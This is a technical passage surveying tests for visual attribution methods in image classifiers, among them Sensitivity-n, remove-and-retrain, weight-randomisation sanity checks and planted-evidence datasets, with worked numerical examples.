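Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, still use insertion and deletion as their main test for image classifiers. They report that the best results come from methods that search directly for a good order of image regions. At each step, a greedy search tries every remaining region and adds the one that most improves the output for the masked image. This takes 2,080 trials for 64 regions. Because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that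 the insertion test measures, a high insertion score shows that the search worked but is weak independent evidence that the heatmap explains the network.

### Sensitivity-n

After two methods disagreed about a picture of a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that uses the values of the scores as well as their order. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion did not. When the researchers set the highest-scoring pixels to zero one by one, the pixels chosen by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect. The researchers concluded that occlusion better describes each pixel in isolation and integrated gradients better describes many pixels together.

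An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set A of n features,

Σᵢ∈A aᵢ = S(x) − S(x with the features in A set to 0).

When n = 1, this is the definition of occlusion. When n equals N, the total number of features, it is completeness with a zero baseline. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), removing both features lowers the output by 7. Occlusion's scores, (5, −1), pass at n = 1 but fail at n = 2, because they add up to 4. Gradient × input gives (8, −1), which passes at n = 2 but fails at n = 1. No pair of scores can pass both, because only occlusion's scores pass at n = 1.

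Since exact agreement is rare, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes:

1. For one input and one value of n, draw 100 random sets of n features.
2. For each set, add up the scores and record how much the output falls when the features in the set become zero.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 falls.
4. Average the correlation over about 1,000 inputs, and repeat for values of n from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features.

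They tested the small digit classifiers mentioned earlier with four activations, a convolutional network on small CIFAR-10 photographs, and Inception V3 on ImageNet photographs. They also trained two classifiers of IMDB film reviews, one with a single hidden layer of 250 units and one with an LSTM. They removed a pixel from a photograph by setting all its colour channels to zero together, and a word from a review by setting its whole vector to zero.

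Occlusion had the highest correlation when the number of removed features, n, was small, as it must at n = 1, but its correlation fell in every experiment as n increased. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did better when n was large, except that LRP failed with sigmoid and softplus activations and DeepLIFT failed with the LSTM. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. In the shallow network for film reviews, the methods agreed almost perfectly, and their correlations were close to the maximum at almost every n.

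A high correlation is a weaker result than Sensitivity-n itself. Doubling every score doesn't change the correlation, and neither does adding a constant c to each one, because every sum of n scores then rises by nc. The test therefore can't be used to check completeness or determine the sign of a single score. Ancona and colleagues infer from correlations near 1 that the inputs contain evidence against the class, but adding a large enough constant to make every score positive would have left those correlations unchanged. Their deletion curves are better evidence, since removing the lowest-scoring pixels of the handwritten zero raised the output.

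### Which models allow a perfect score

Ancona and colleagues also state a theorem that their methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task in question. Linearity is sufficient because removing a set of features then subtracts exactly their terms wᵢxᵢ from the output. The proof that linearity is necessary has a gap. It assumes that every non-linear model has two features whose joint removal changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each one separately. A non-linear function with no interactions between features has no such pair.

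Take f = ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ at (3, 1), where f is 3:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output on removal | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient × input, LRP with the bias in the denominator | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Integrated gradients and occlusion pass at every n although the function is not linear, while gradient × input fails. The theorem does not hold even if it requires all the methods to pass together, because they all pass on ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which is not linear when inputs can have either sign. At (2, −1), every method in the table gives (2, 0), and removing the features lowers the output by exactly these amounts.

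The correct condition is that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. To prove this, suppose that some scores pass for every set at every input. Subtract the equation for all features except i from the equation for all features:

aᵢ = S(x with every feature except xᵢ set to 0) − S(0).

The right-hand side depends only on xᵢ. By completeness, S(x) is S(0) plus the sum of these scores, so the model is a sum of functions, one per feature. Conversely, for any such model, occlusion and integrated gradients give each feature the change in its own function between zero and xᵢ, so they pass at every n. Gradient × input does so at every input only if each function is a straight line on each side of zero.

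This corrected version fits Ancona and colleagues' description of the shallow review classifier, in which each word contributes independently of its context. It also supports their broader point that one score per feature can't capture interactions.

### What takes the place of a removed feature

Pixel flipping, deletion and Sensitivity-n all run the trained network on images unlike its training images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects. A steep deletion curve can therefore come from the images being unfamiliar to the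 network rather than from the loss of important pixels.

Removing pixels produces unnatural images, so one option is to compare each method with removal in a random order, which has the same problem. This helps only if the artefacts are similar, and scattered grey pixels look very different from one large grey patch. Another option is to replace the pixels with something less conspicuous. Hesse and colleagues use a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. Researchers have also averaged over likely values for the missing pixels, but Ancona and colleagues found this extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed value.

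The correct ranking of features also depends on the values that replace them. For the linear model S = x₁ + 2x₂ at (3, 1), the contributions relative to zero are 3 and 2, so x₁ should rank first. If the test instead replaces the features with their averages, say (2.5, 0), removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.5 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2. An attribution that is correct for a zero baseline then ranks the features in the wrong order for this test. The test therefore favours methods that share its baseline, regardless of how well they analyse the network.

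The best approach is to choose a replacement value that suits the question and use it as the baseline for every method that accepts one. This requires care with preprocessing. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digit images from −1 for background to 1 for ink, so their removal test, which set pixels to zero, turned background pixels mid-grey and added some ink to the empty parts of the image.

### Remove and retrain

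Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unnatural images by training new networks on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, by the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
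4. Repeat this for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with five new networks each time.

Low accuracy supports the heatmap, because the pixels it ranked highest evidently carried information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector, which does not use the network.

The ROAR experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs. On all three, the input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random removal, whatever share of the pixels was removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't beat random removal either. Two of its variants, which average the squares of the noisy gradients or take their variance (VarGrad), beat it by a wide margin.

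The basic methods did poorly on ROAR partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which left pixels with large negative scores in the image. Squaring the scores first, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, made these methods slightly better than random. The published failure of "gradients" on ROAR therefore does not apply to saliency maps in the narrow sense, although their advantage over random removal would still be small.

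### A different network

The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates new networks instead of the one the heatmap explains. Srinivas and Fleuret, who used both pixel removal and ROAR, warn that retraining can lead a network to use parts of the image it previously ignored. They conclude that no completely rigorous test exists yet. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

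Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is a good argument, because if the original network had ignored those pixels, it would be just as accurate on the altered images, and a new network could learn to do the same. But if accuracy doesn't drop, we learn little about whether the original network used those pixels. Suppose that two features are identical copies of the label and the original network uses only the first. The correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature, but a network retrained without it can use the second, so accuracy doesn't drop and ROAR gives the correct attribution the worst possible result.

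Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that testing several shares would reveal a sudden drop once every copy is gone. They also defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features,

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10,

where z determines the label, η is a disturbance shared by all the features, εᵢ is noise, and aᵢ is non-zero for only four features. They removed the twelve uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, which they regard as a misleadingly good result for a bad ranking. With retraining, it stayed level until the informative features began to disappear.

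The weights of the linear model suggest a different interpretation. With plenty of data, least squares gives feature i a weight proportional to

aᵢ − c · dᵢ, where c = Σₖaₖdₖ/(Σₖdₖ² + 0.01).

An uninformative feature has aᵢ = 0, but its weight is −c · dᵢ, which is generally not zero. The model uses these features to cancel the disturbance, just as the earlier model S = x₁ − x₂ used x₂. Removing them breaks the trained model, so the fall without retraining correctly reflects the model's dependence on them. ROAR's result is also correct, because a new model can recover the label by cancelling the disturbance using only the four informative features. The two results differ because ROAR tests the information left in the data rather than the trained model.

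### Blurry heatmaps do better

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a retrained network can often fill in scattered gaps. This may explain some poor ROAR results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR, and took this as evidence that satisfying axioms such as completeness isn't enough. That may be true, but integrated gradients could also do poorly because its scores are scattered.

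Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of the pattern directly, and updated the work for a workshop in 2026. They removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained:

| Share removed (%) | Accuracy, random pixels (%) | Accuracy, random rectangle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.56 | 65.86 |
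| 50 | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 90 | 61.95 | 5.33 |

Neither choice uses any information about a network, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation.

Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of real methods, using either a Gaussian filter or a filter that gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. They tested nine kinds of heatmap on three image collections, removing three different shares of the pixels. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and the neighbourhood filter improved it in 74. Even before blurring, smoother masks were associated with lower accuracy, and a linear fit across the methods explained between 82 and 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

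The paper supports its warning with a theorem from information theory, which implies that processing a heatmap without using the network cannot add information about that network. The scores can still improve. In one example, the input is two random binary pixels and the label equals the first. The heatmap highlights the first pixel in half of the cases and the second in the others, depending on the model. After retraining, the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. If a filter makes every heatmap highlight the first pixel, the best accuracy falls to 50 per cent, which counts as an improvement even though the heatmaps no longer depend on the model.

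The gains from blurring could be real despite the theorem. A filter can't add information, but it can reduce noise, and an average over neighbouring pixels may estimate a region's importance better than the individual scores do. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of spurious gains, because they contain no information to recover. The success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad also needs caution, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

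Another weakness of retraining is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. The new network can still identify a bird from a blank patch with the bird's exact outline. A corrected test, remove and debias (ROAD), changes the removal procedure to reduce such leaks. ROAD still favoured blurred heatmaps, with the Gaussian filter improving 78 of 81 comparisons and the neighbourhood filter 76. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each heatmap's smoothness along with its ROAR score. They also cite two proposals from 2025: F-Fidelity, a removal test intended to be more robust, and FRIES, a framework for estimating how inconsistent such metrics are.

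### Metrics that disagree

If removal tests all measured the same quality, they would rank methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett and colleagues tested whether they do, using one CIFAR-10 classifier and all 10,000 test images. They compared saliency maps, gradient × input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines), with an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image by replacing them with either the dataset average or random colours.

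When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input did best if they were replaced with the average, and DeepSHAP did best if they were replaced with random values. The average was zero in this network's units, and zero is also the implicit baseline of gradient × input, which may explain why that method did best with the average. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the order was reversed, with the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition doing best and gradient × input doing worst under both replacements.

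Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations for this reversal. The edge detector gives its lowest scores to flat areas of colour, and painting over these hardly affects the classifier. Gradient × input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so the test removes these first. Removing them should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80 per cent, both methods did better than random. This result supports measuring a difference between logits instead of a probability.

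The rankings also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely the rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. It was at most 0.48 for any metric, and at most 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score may therefore be a poor guide to whether it gives the best heatmap for a particular photograph.

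Tomsett and colleagues also compared pixel flipping with "faithfulness", the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when that pixel alone changes. This is essentially Sensitivity-n at n = 1. Across images, the correlation between faithfulness and pixel flipping, with the most relevant pixels flipped first, ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for saliency maps. Even two versions of pixel flipping that differed only in replacement colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

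These figures come from a single network, and the researchers present them as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Some of the disagreement is also legitimate, since occlusion should rank first when a test removes single pixels but can rank lower when it removes large sets, as happened in the Sensitivity-n experiments. A ranking based on one removal test, including one based on the removal scores reported for LibraGrad, therefore applies only to the replacement values, removal order and output used in that test.

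### Using proved equivalences to check a test

Without a known correct heatmap, it is hard to tell whether a difference between two methods' scores comes from the methods or from the test. The answer is known when two methods provably produce the same heatmap. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, so any sound test must give them the same score.

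Hesse and colleagues report such a comparison for a version of AlexNet without biases. They used four tests, all of which replace pixels with the blurred photograph:

- Keep positive masks all the pixels with negative scores, then the others from the least positive to the most positive. It measures the area under the curve of the class logit, which should stay high.
- Keep negative does the same for negative scores, and the logit should be low.
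- Keep absolute retains the pixels with the largest absolute scores and measures accuracy, which should stay high.
- Remove absolute masks those pixels first, and accuracy should fall.

| Method | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep absolute (higher is better) | Remove absolute (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
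| Integrated gradients, 128 points | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Input gradient | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Random scores | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

Gradient × input and integrated gradients have identical scores on three tests and differ by 0.04 on the fourth. Their exact attributions are equal, so this gap must come from the numerical approximation of the integral or some other detail of the calculation. Differences of roughly this size on that test are therefore meaningless. The input gradient does about 2 points worse on the same test, which is far too much for numerical error of this size to explain.

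The rest of the table shows why one test isn't enough. The input gradient is no better than random on the tests that use signs, as expected, because the sign of a slope need not match the sign of a contribution. But it has the best result on the last test, ahead of both complete methods. In the ordinary AlexNet, however, integrated gradients does better on that test, with 11.12 against the input gradient's 11.82.

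A sound test must give equivalent methods equal scores, but doing so does not show that the test measures faithfulness. Any repeatable calculation that uses only the heatmap, the image and the network gives the same score for the same heatmap, even if it measures nothing useful. Comparing the scores can still expose programming errors, inconsistent preprocessing and too few integration points.

Knowing when two methods are equivalent can also help narrow down why their results differ. Tomsett and colleagues set all the biases in their classifier to zero. If the network had no other constants, DeepSHAP with a single baseline of zero would reduce to gradient × input, except possibly at max-pooling layers. The gap they found between the two methods must therefore come from the baselines, the max-pooling rule, the batch normalisation constants or the software.

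A complementary check would use a network on which the methods are known to differ, such as the ordinary AlexNet, but Hesse and colleagues didn't run gradient × input through the four tests on that network. If gradient × input had scored the same as integrated gradients there too, the tests would be too insensitive to tell the two methods apart.

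## Tests with randomised weights and planted evidence

Removal tests change the input to a fixed network. In randomisation tests, researchers instead replace the trained weights with random ones, keep the input the same and check whether the heatmap changes. If it doesn't, it can't explain anything the network learned. In a third kind of test, researchers plant evidence by building the images or the network so that they know in advance which features can matter.

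### Randomising weights or labels

An edge detector uses no network at all, yet its output can look much like a published heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore looked for a check that doesn't rely on appearance. They tried three kinds of randomisation:

- In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the output layer, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the input.
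- In independent randomisation, they replaced the weights of one layer and kept all the others.
- In label randomisation, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones.

They applied the weight tests to Inception v3, randomising it in 17 steps. They applied both kinds of test to small networks for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They measured the similarity between heatmaps with the rank correlation of the scores, once with signs and once with absolute values. For photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two heatmaps.

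| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Heatmap changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Heatmap changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two) | Almost no change | Fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Depends on the measure |

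In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided backpropagation gave almost identical heatmaps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights.

The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than it appears in the table. On Inception v3, its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of guided backpropagation did after the weights were randomised.

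Adebayo and colleagues explain the surviving outlines with a network that applies one convolution and a ReLU, then sums the results. A pixel's derivative depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes at edges. For example, let f be the sum of ReLU(2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) along a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5. The derivatives for the four inner pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1, which differ from 1 only at the two pixels beside the jump from 1 to 5. Even the plain gradient can therefore show outlines in a network with untrained filters.

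### Absolute values and shared zeros

The mixed result for integrated gradients comes largely from how researchers compare the scores. A workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Replying in *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity on MNIST to using absolute values and including black pixels.

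Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline their integrated gradients scores are zero in every network. Suppose that a share p of the pixels has a score of zero in both heatmaps and that the other absolute scores are unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then

3p/(3p + (1 − p)²).

This is 0.86 if half the pixels are zero and 0.98 if 80 per cent are, so two unrelated sets of scores look almost identical.

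When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It stayed above zero because integrated gradients multiplies by the same input in both networks, which gives bright pixels larger scores in both. Multiplying an image separately by two independent random vectors gave products with an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. Adebayo and colleagues found the same in the later paper.

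Integrated gradients therefore passes the randomisation test if the explanation is the list of signed scores, but does badly if it is a picture of their absolute values. The sum of the scores also approached zero as Sundararajan and Taly randomised the network, but rescaling each picture hides this change. They concede that researchers still need to find out how people read such pictures. Someone who sees only absolute values may mistake the shape of the digit for evidence about the network.

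### The choice of task

Even a correct heatmap can change little when the network's weights are randomised if the image contains only one object. In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing to highlight, and a random network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test because it determines both the images and what the trained network learns from them.

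They designed tasks on which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the addition and another the digit, and both reached an accuracy of 99 per cent.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the object from a fixed group of five classes, such as espresso, and the other photograph was irrelevant. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

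Guided backpropagation now gave visibly different heatmaps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, both guided backpropagation and the input gradient highlighted the relevant object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test is no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They judged example heatmaps by eye and reported no similarity scores. They also compared trained networks with entirely random ones, so a method that depended only on the lower layers could pass their test. The earlier finding still stands that guided backpropagation heatmaps hardly change with the upper layers or the chosen class. Their experiments do show that failing on single-object images isn't enough to prove that a method ignores the weights.

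### What survives in a partly random network

Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer, so the first steps leave most of the network unchanged. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give three reasons why a correct heatmap may change only a little after these steps.

If the layers that keep their trained weights do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever the weights in the layers above. Its attribution should therefore be zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

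Large activations also tend to remain influential when the weights applied to them are randomised. In the two-unit network without biases, the hidden values at (2, 1) are 1 and 4. If the output weights 3 and 1 are replaced with independent normal weights with mean zero and equal spread, the second unit still makes the larger contribution, in absolute value, in 84 per cent of draws. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for groups of activations. They assume that each large activation is at least ten times each small one and that the large ones add up to a positive contribution. The probability that the small ones contribute more is then at most 3 per cent if the groups are equally numerous, and at most 25 per cent if there are a hundred times as many small activations as large ones.

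Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP heatmap barely changed because most of the relevance passed through the skip connection. The relevance that passed through the randomised convolution changed considerably.

A heatmap can also change for the wrong reason. For one window of two heatmaps with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance s₁₂, SSIM is

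(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) · (2s₁₂ + C₂)/(s₁² + s₂² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both means are 0, both variances are 1 and C₂ is negligible, SSIM equals the covariance. Adding independent noise of variance v to each heatmap divides it by 1 + v. Noise as strong as the original signal thus halves the similarity and improves the test result, although it makes the explanation worse. Scores drawn at random do best of all.

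Binder and colleagues suspect that noise helps the gradient in this way. In their own removal test, which replaced patches of photographs with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the input gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The two kinds of test therefore can't both be ranking methods by the same quality. But this result doesn't vindicate guided backpropagation, because removal tests are themselves biased towards smooth heatmaps.

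They recommend the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check. It can show that a heatmap depends on the weights, but a larger change in the heatmap is not evidence of a better explanation.

### A parameter that gradients cannot detect

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a constant to a logit's final bias shifts the logit by that constant for every input but leaves its input gradients unchanged. In the two-unit network, adding 2 raises the output at (2, 1) from 7 to 9, and the gradient stays at (4, −1). If a competing class has a logit of 8, the classifier's answer changes too.

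The scores from gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion don't change either, because the constant is also present at the baseline or after part of the input is removed. LRP gives the same scores if the denominator includes the bias. In the full gradient, the change appears in a separate bias term, but the FullGrad heatmap leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

All these methods would fail a randomisation test restricted to the final bias, even though their scores are correct, because changing that bias alters neither the slope of the logit nor any feature's share of the difference from the baseline. A heatmap should change with a parameter only if that parameter affects the quantity the heatmap is meant to explain. For the same reason, none of these heatmaps can explain a decision that depends on the final bias.

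### Revised randomisation tests

The test is still widely used. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as a measure of fidelity and notes that it can apply to any type of explanation with a suitable similarity measure. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions meant to remove the advantage that noise gives a method.

Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that fewer trained features remain. On photographs, averaging worsened the results for the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed those for guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for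 some of the gradient's advantage, but most of the difference remains.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each heatmap into bins and computes the entropy H of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

(H(random) − H(trained))/H(trained).

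Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to become more complex when the network becomes random, so a higher Efficient MPRT result is better. But the test measures complexity as the entropy of a histogram of scores, which ignores their positions. If randomisation changes the scores of four pixels from (3, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 3, 1, 0), every pixel's score changes but the entropy doesn't, so the result is zero. Efficient MPRT can therefore miss changes that the original test was designed to find.

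The new measure changed the rankings considerably and placed guided backpropagation above the gradient-based methods. Random scores generally ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. All ten methods reacted to randomisation to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

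They also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether small disturbances leave the results unchanged and large ones change them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reliability over 16 combinations of network and methods is 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.61 for the original. Each new version improved modestly on the original, scoring higher in 12 of the 16 combinations, often by less than the variation between repeated runs.

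The test scores can be hard to interpret, as they are for Grad-CAM. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports Grad-CAM scores at or near zero on all three tests for three image classifiers, and concludes that the tests are unsuited to the method. The paper treats lower scores as better throughout. A score near zero is a good result when the test measures similarity, but in efficient MPRT it means that the heatmap's complexity did not change, which Hedström and colleagues count as neutral.

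### Grids and disconnected parts

Randomisation tests can't show that a heatmap marks the right features. To test that, researchers need images for which they know at least part of the answer. One way is to put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and ask for an explanation of one class. The localisation score is

L = positive scores in the correct cell / positive scores in the whole grid.

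A uniform heatmap scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. The test's weakness is that the network sees all four photographs. If two of them show different breeds of dog, features of one may raise the logit of the other, and a heatmap that correctly shows this loses points.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this uncertainty by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The other three photographs cannot affect the output being explained, so any score outside the correct cell is wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

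They computed 2,000 heatmaps per method and test for VGG11 and ResNet-18, using photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. In DiFull, the input gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored nearly perfectly. This follows from the chain rule, because every path from a disconnected photograph to the output has a weight of zero, so the result is mainly a check on the software. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output.

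Grad-CAM did not pass. Suppose one feature map has the values (2, 0, 0, 2) in the four cells because the first and last contain the same class. Only the first cell is connected, with a derivative of 1. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives (1, 0, 0, 0) to 0.25 and multiplies the whole map by that average, which gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), so L is 0.5. Multiplying each value by its own derivative gives (2, 0, 0, 0), so L is 1. Rao and colleagues' heatmaps showed the same error, with high scores in both corners.

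DiFull can prove that a score is wrong, but not that it is right. A heatmap that spread its scores evenly over the correct cell would pass, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the correct scores within a cell. Guided backpropagation passes even though it can ignore which class the network is scoring, so DiFull and the randomisation test detect different faults.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

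On the ordinary grids, Grad-CAM seemed far better than the pixel-level methods, whose positive scores were spread almost evenly over the four cells. The comparison was unequal because Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the classification head, while the other methods have to explain the entire network.

Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. At the final layer, gradient × input and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Nearly all of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from the layer where it was applied, not from its formula. Grad-CAM localised poorly at early layers.

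Blurring also closed much of the gap at the input. With a wide Gaussian filter on VGG11, integrated gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images, with the rank correlation between their localisation scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80. This suggests that the scattered pixel scores contained the right regional information. However, each cell covers a quarter of the grid, so the test is too coarse to show whether the filter destroyed fine detail.

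On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which VGG11 lacks. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer consistently improved gradient × input. They attribute this to normalisation centring the activations around zero, which scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves much of the evidence into the biases. This fits the earlier result that integrated gradients, unlike gradient × input, divides the effect of the biases among the features.

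### Planted evidence that moves

A grid test specifies which photograph should matter, but the network was not trained on grids. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, instead trained networks on images with planted evidence. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks in random order, a digit that determines the class and an uninformative pattern. The input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained to resist adversarial examples concentrated on the digit. When the digit was always in the same place, the gradients of ordinary networks concentrated on it too.

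A model with two features shows how this can happen. In each input, one feature, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other is 0. The function f = x₁ + x₂ classifies every input correctly. At (1, 0) its gradient is (1, 1), although only x₁ contains evidence. The gradient is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since the output is equally sensitive to both features, but gradient × input correctly attributes the output to x₁ alone, giving (1, 0).

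The uninformative block in BlockMNIST contains a pattern, so multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't necessarily remove the block from the saliency map. Integrated gradients would give the block a score of exactly zero if the baseline contained the same pattern there. The study is therefore strong evidence against using a saliency map to locate the evidence in a single image, but not against using the gradient to measure sensitivity.

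In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds that allows finer tests. The software that draws the birds can leave out a beak or a wing without leaving a grey patch. They estimated each part's importance from how removing it changed the network's output, and compared these estimates with the heatmaps for 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods.

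This reference value is the effect of removing one part, so it shares occlusion's weakness. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a bird, both get an importance of zero. Integrated gradients would score worse for dividing the credit between them. A good result on such a test shows that the scores predict the effect of removing single parts, but not that they divide the output correctly.

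### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same architecture from different random weights gives a network with similar accuracy but not necessarily similar heatmaps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the input gradients of image classifiers vary considerably between such runs. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and other methods varied by different amounts, but each could highlight different features in different runs. Averaging over many networks removed the variation.

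These differences may not be errors, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, and each heatmap may correctly describe its own network. The differences are still a problem for anyone who wants to use a single network's heatmaps to learn about the data, for example which part of a tissue sample indicates a disease.

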